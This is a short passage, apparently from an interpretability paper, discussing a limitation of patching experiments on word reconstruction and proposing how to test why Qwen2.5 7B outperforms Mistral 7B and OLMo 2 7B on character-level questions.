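The patching experiments used English words, mostly without context, on twelve models that did not include Qwen, Mistral or OLMo. The results therefore can't explain why Qwen2.5 7B answers character-level questions so much better than Mistral 7B or OLMo 2 7B. Measuring reconstruction similarity in these three models, using words from the benchmark questions, would show whether Qwen2.5 7B is more robust because it rebuilds more words or because it makes better use of the words it doesn't rebuild.
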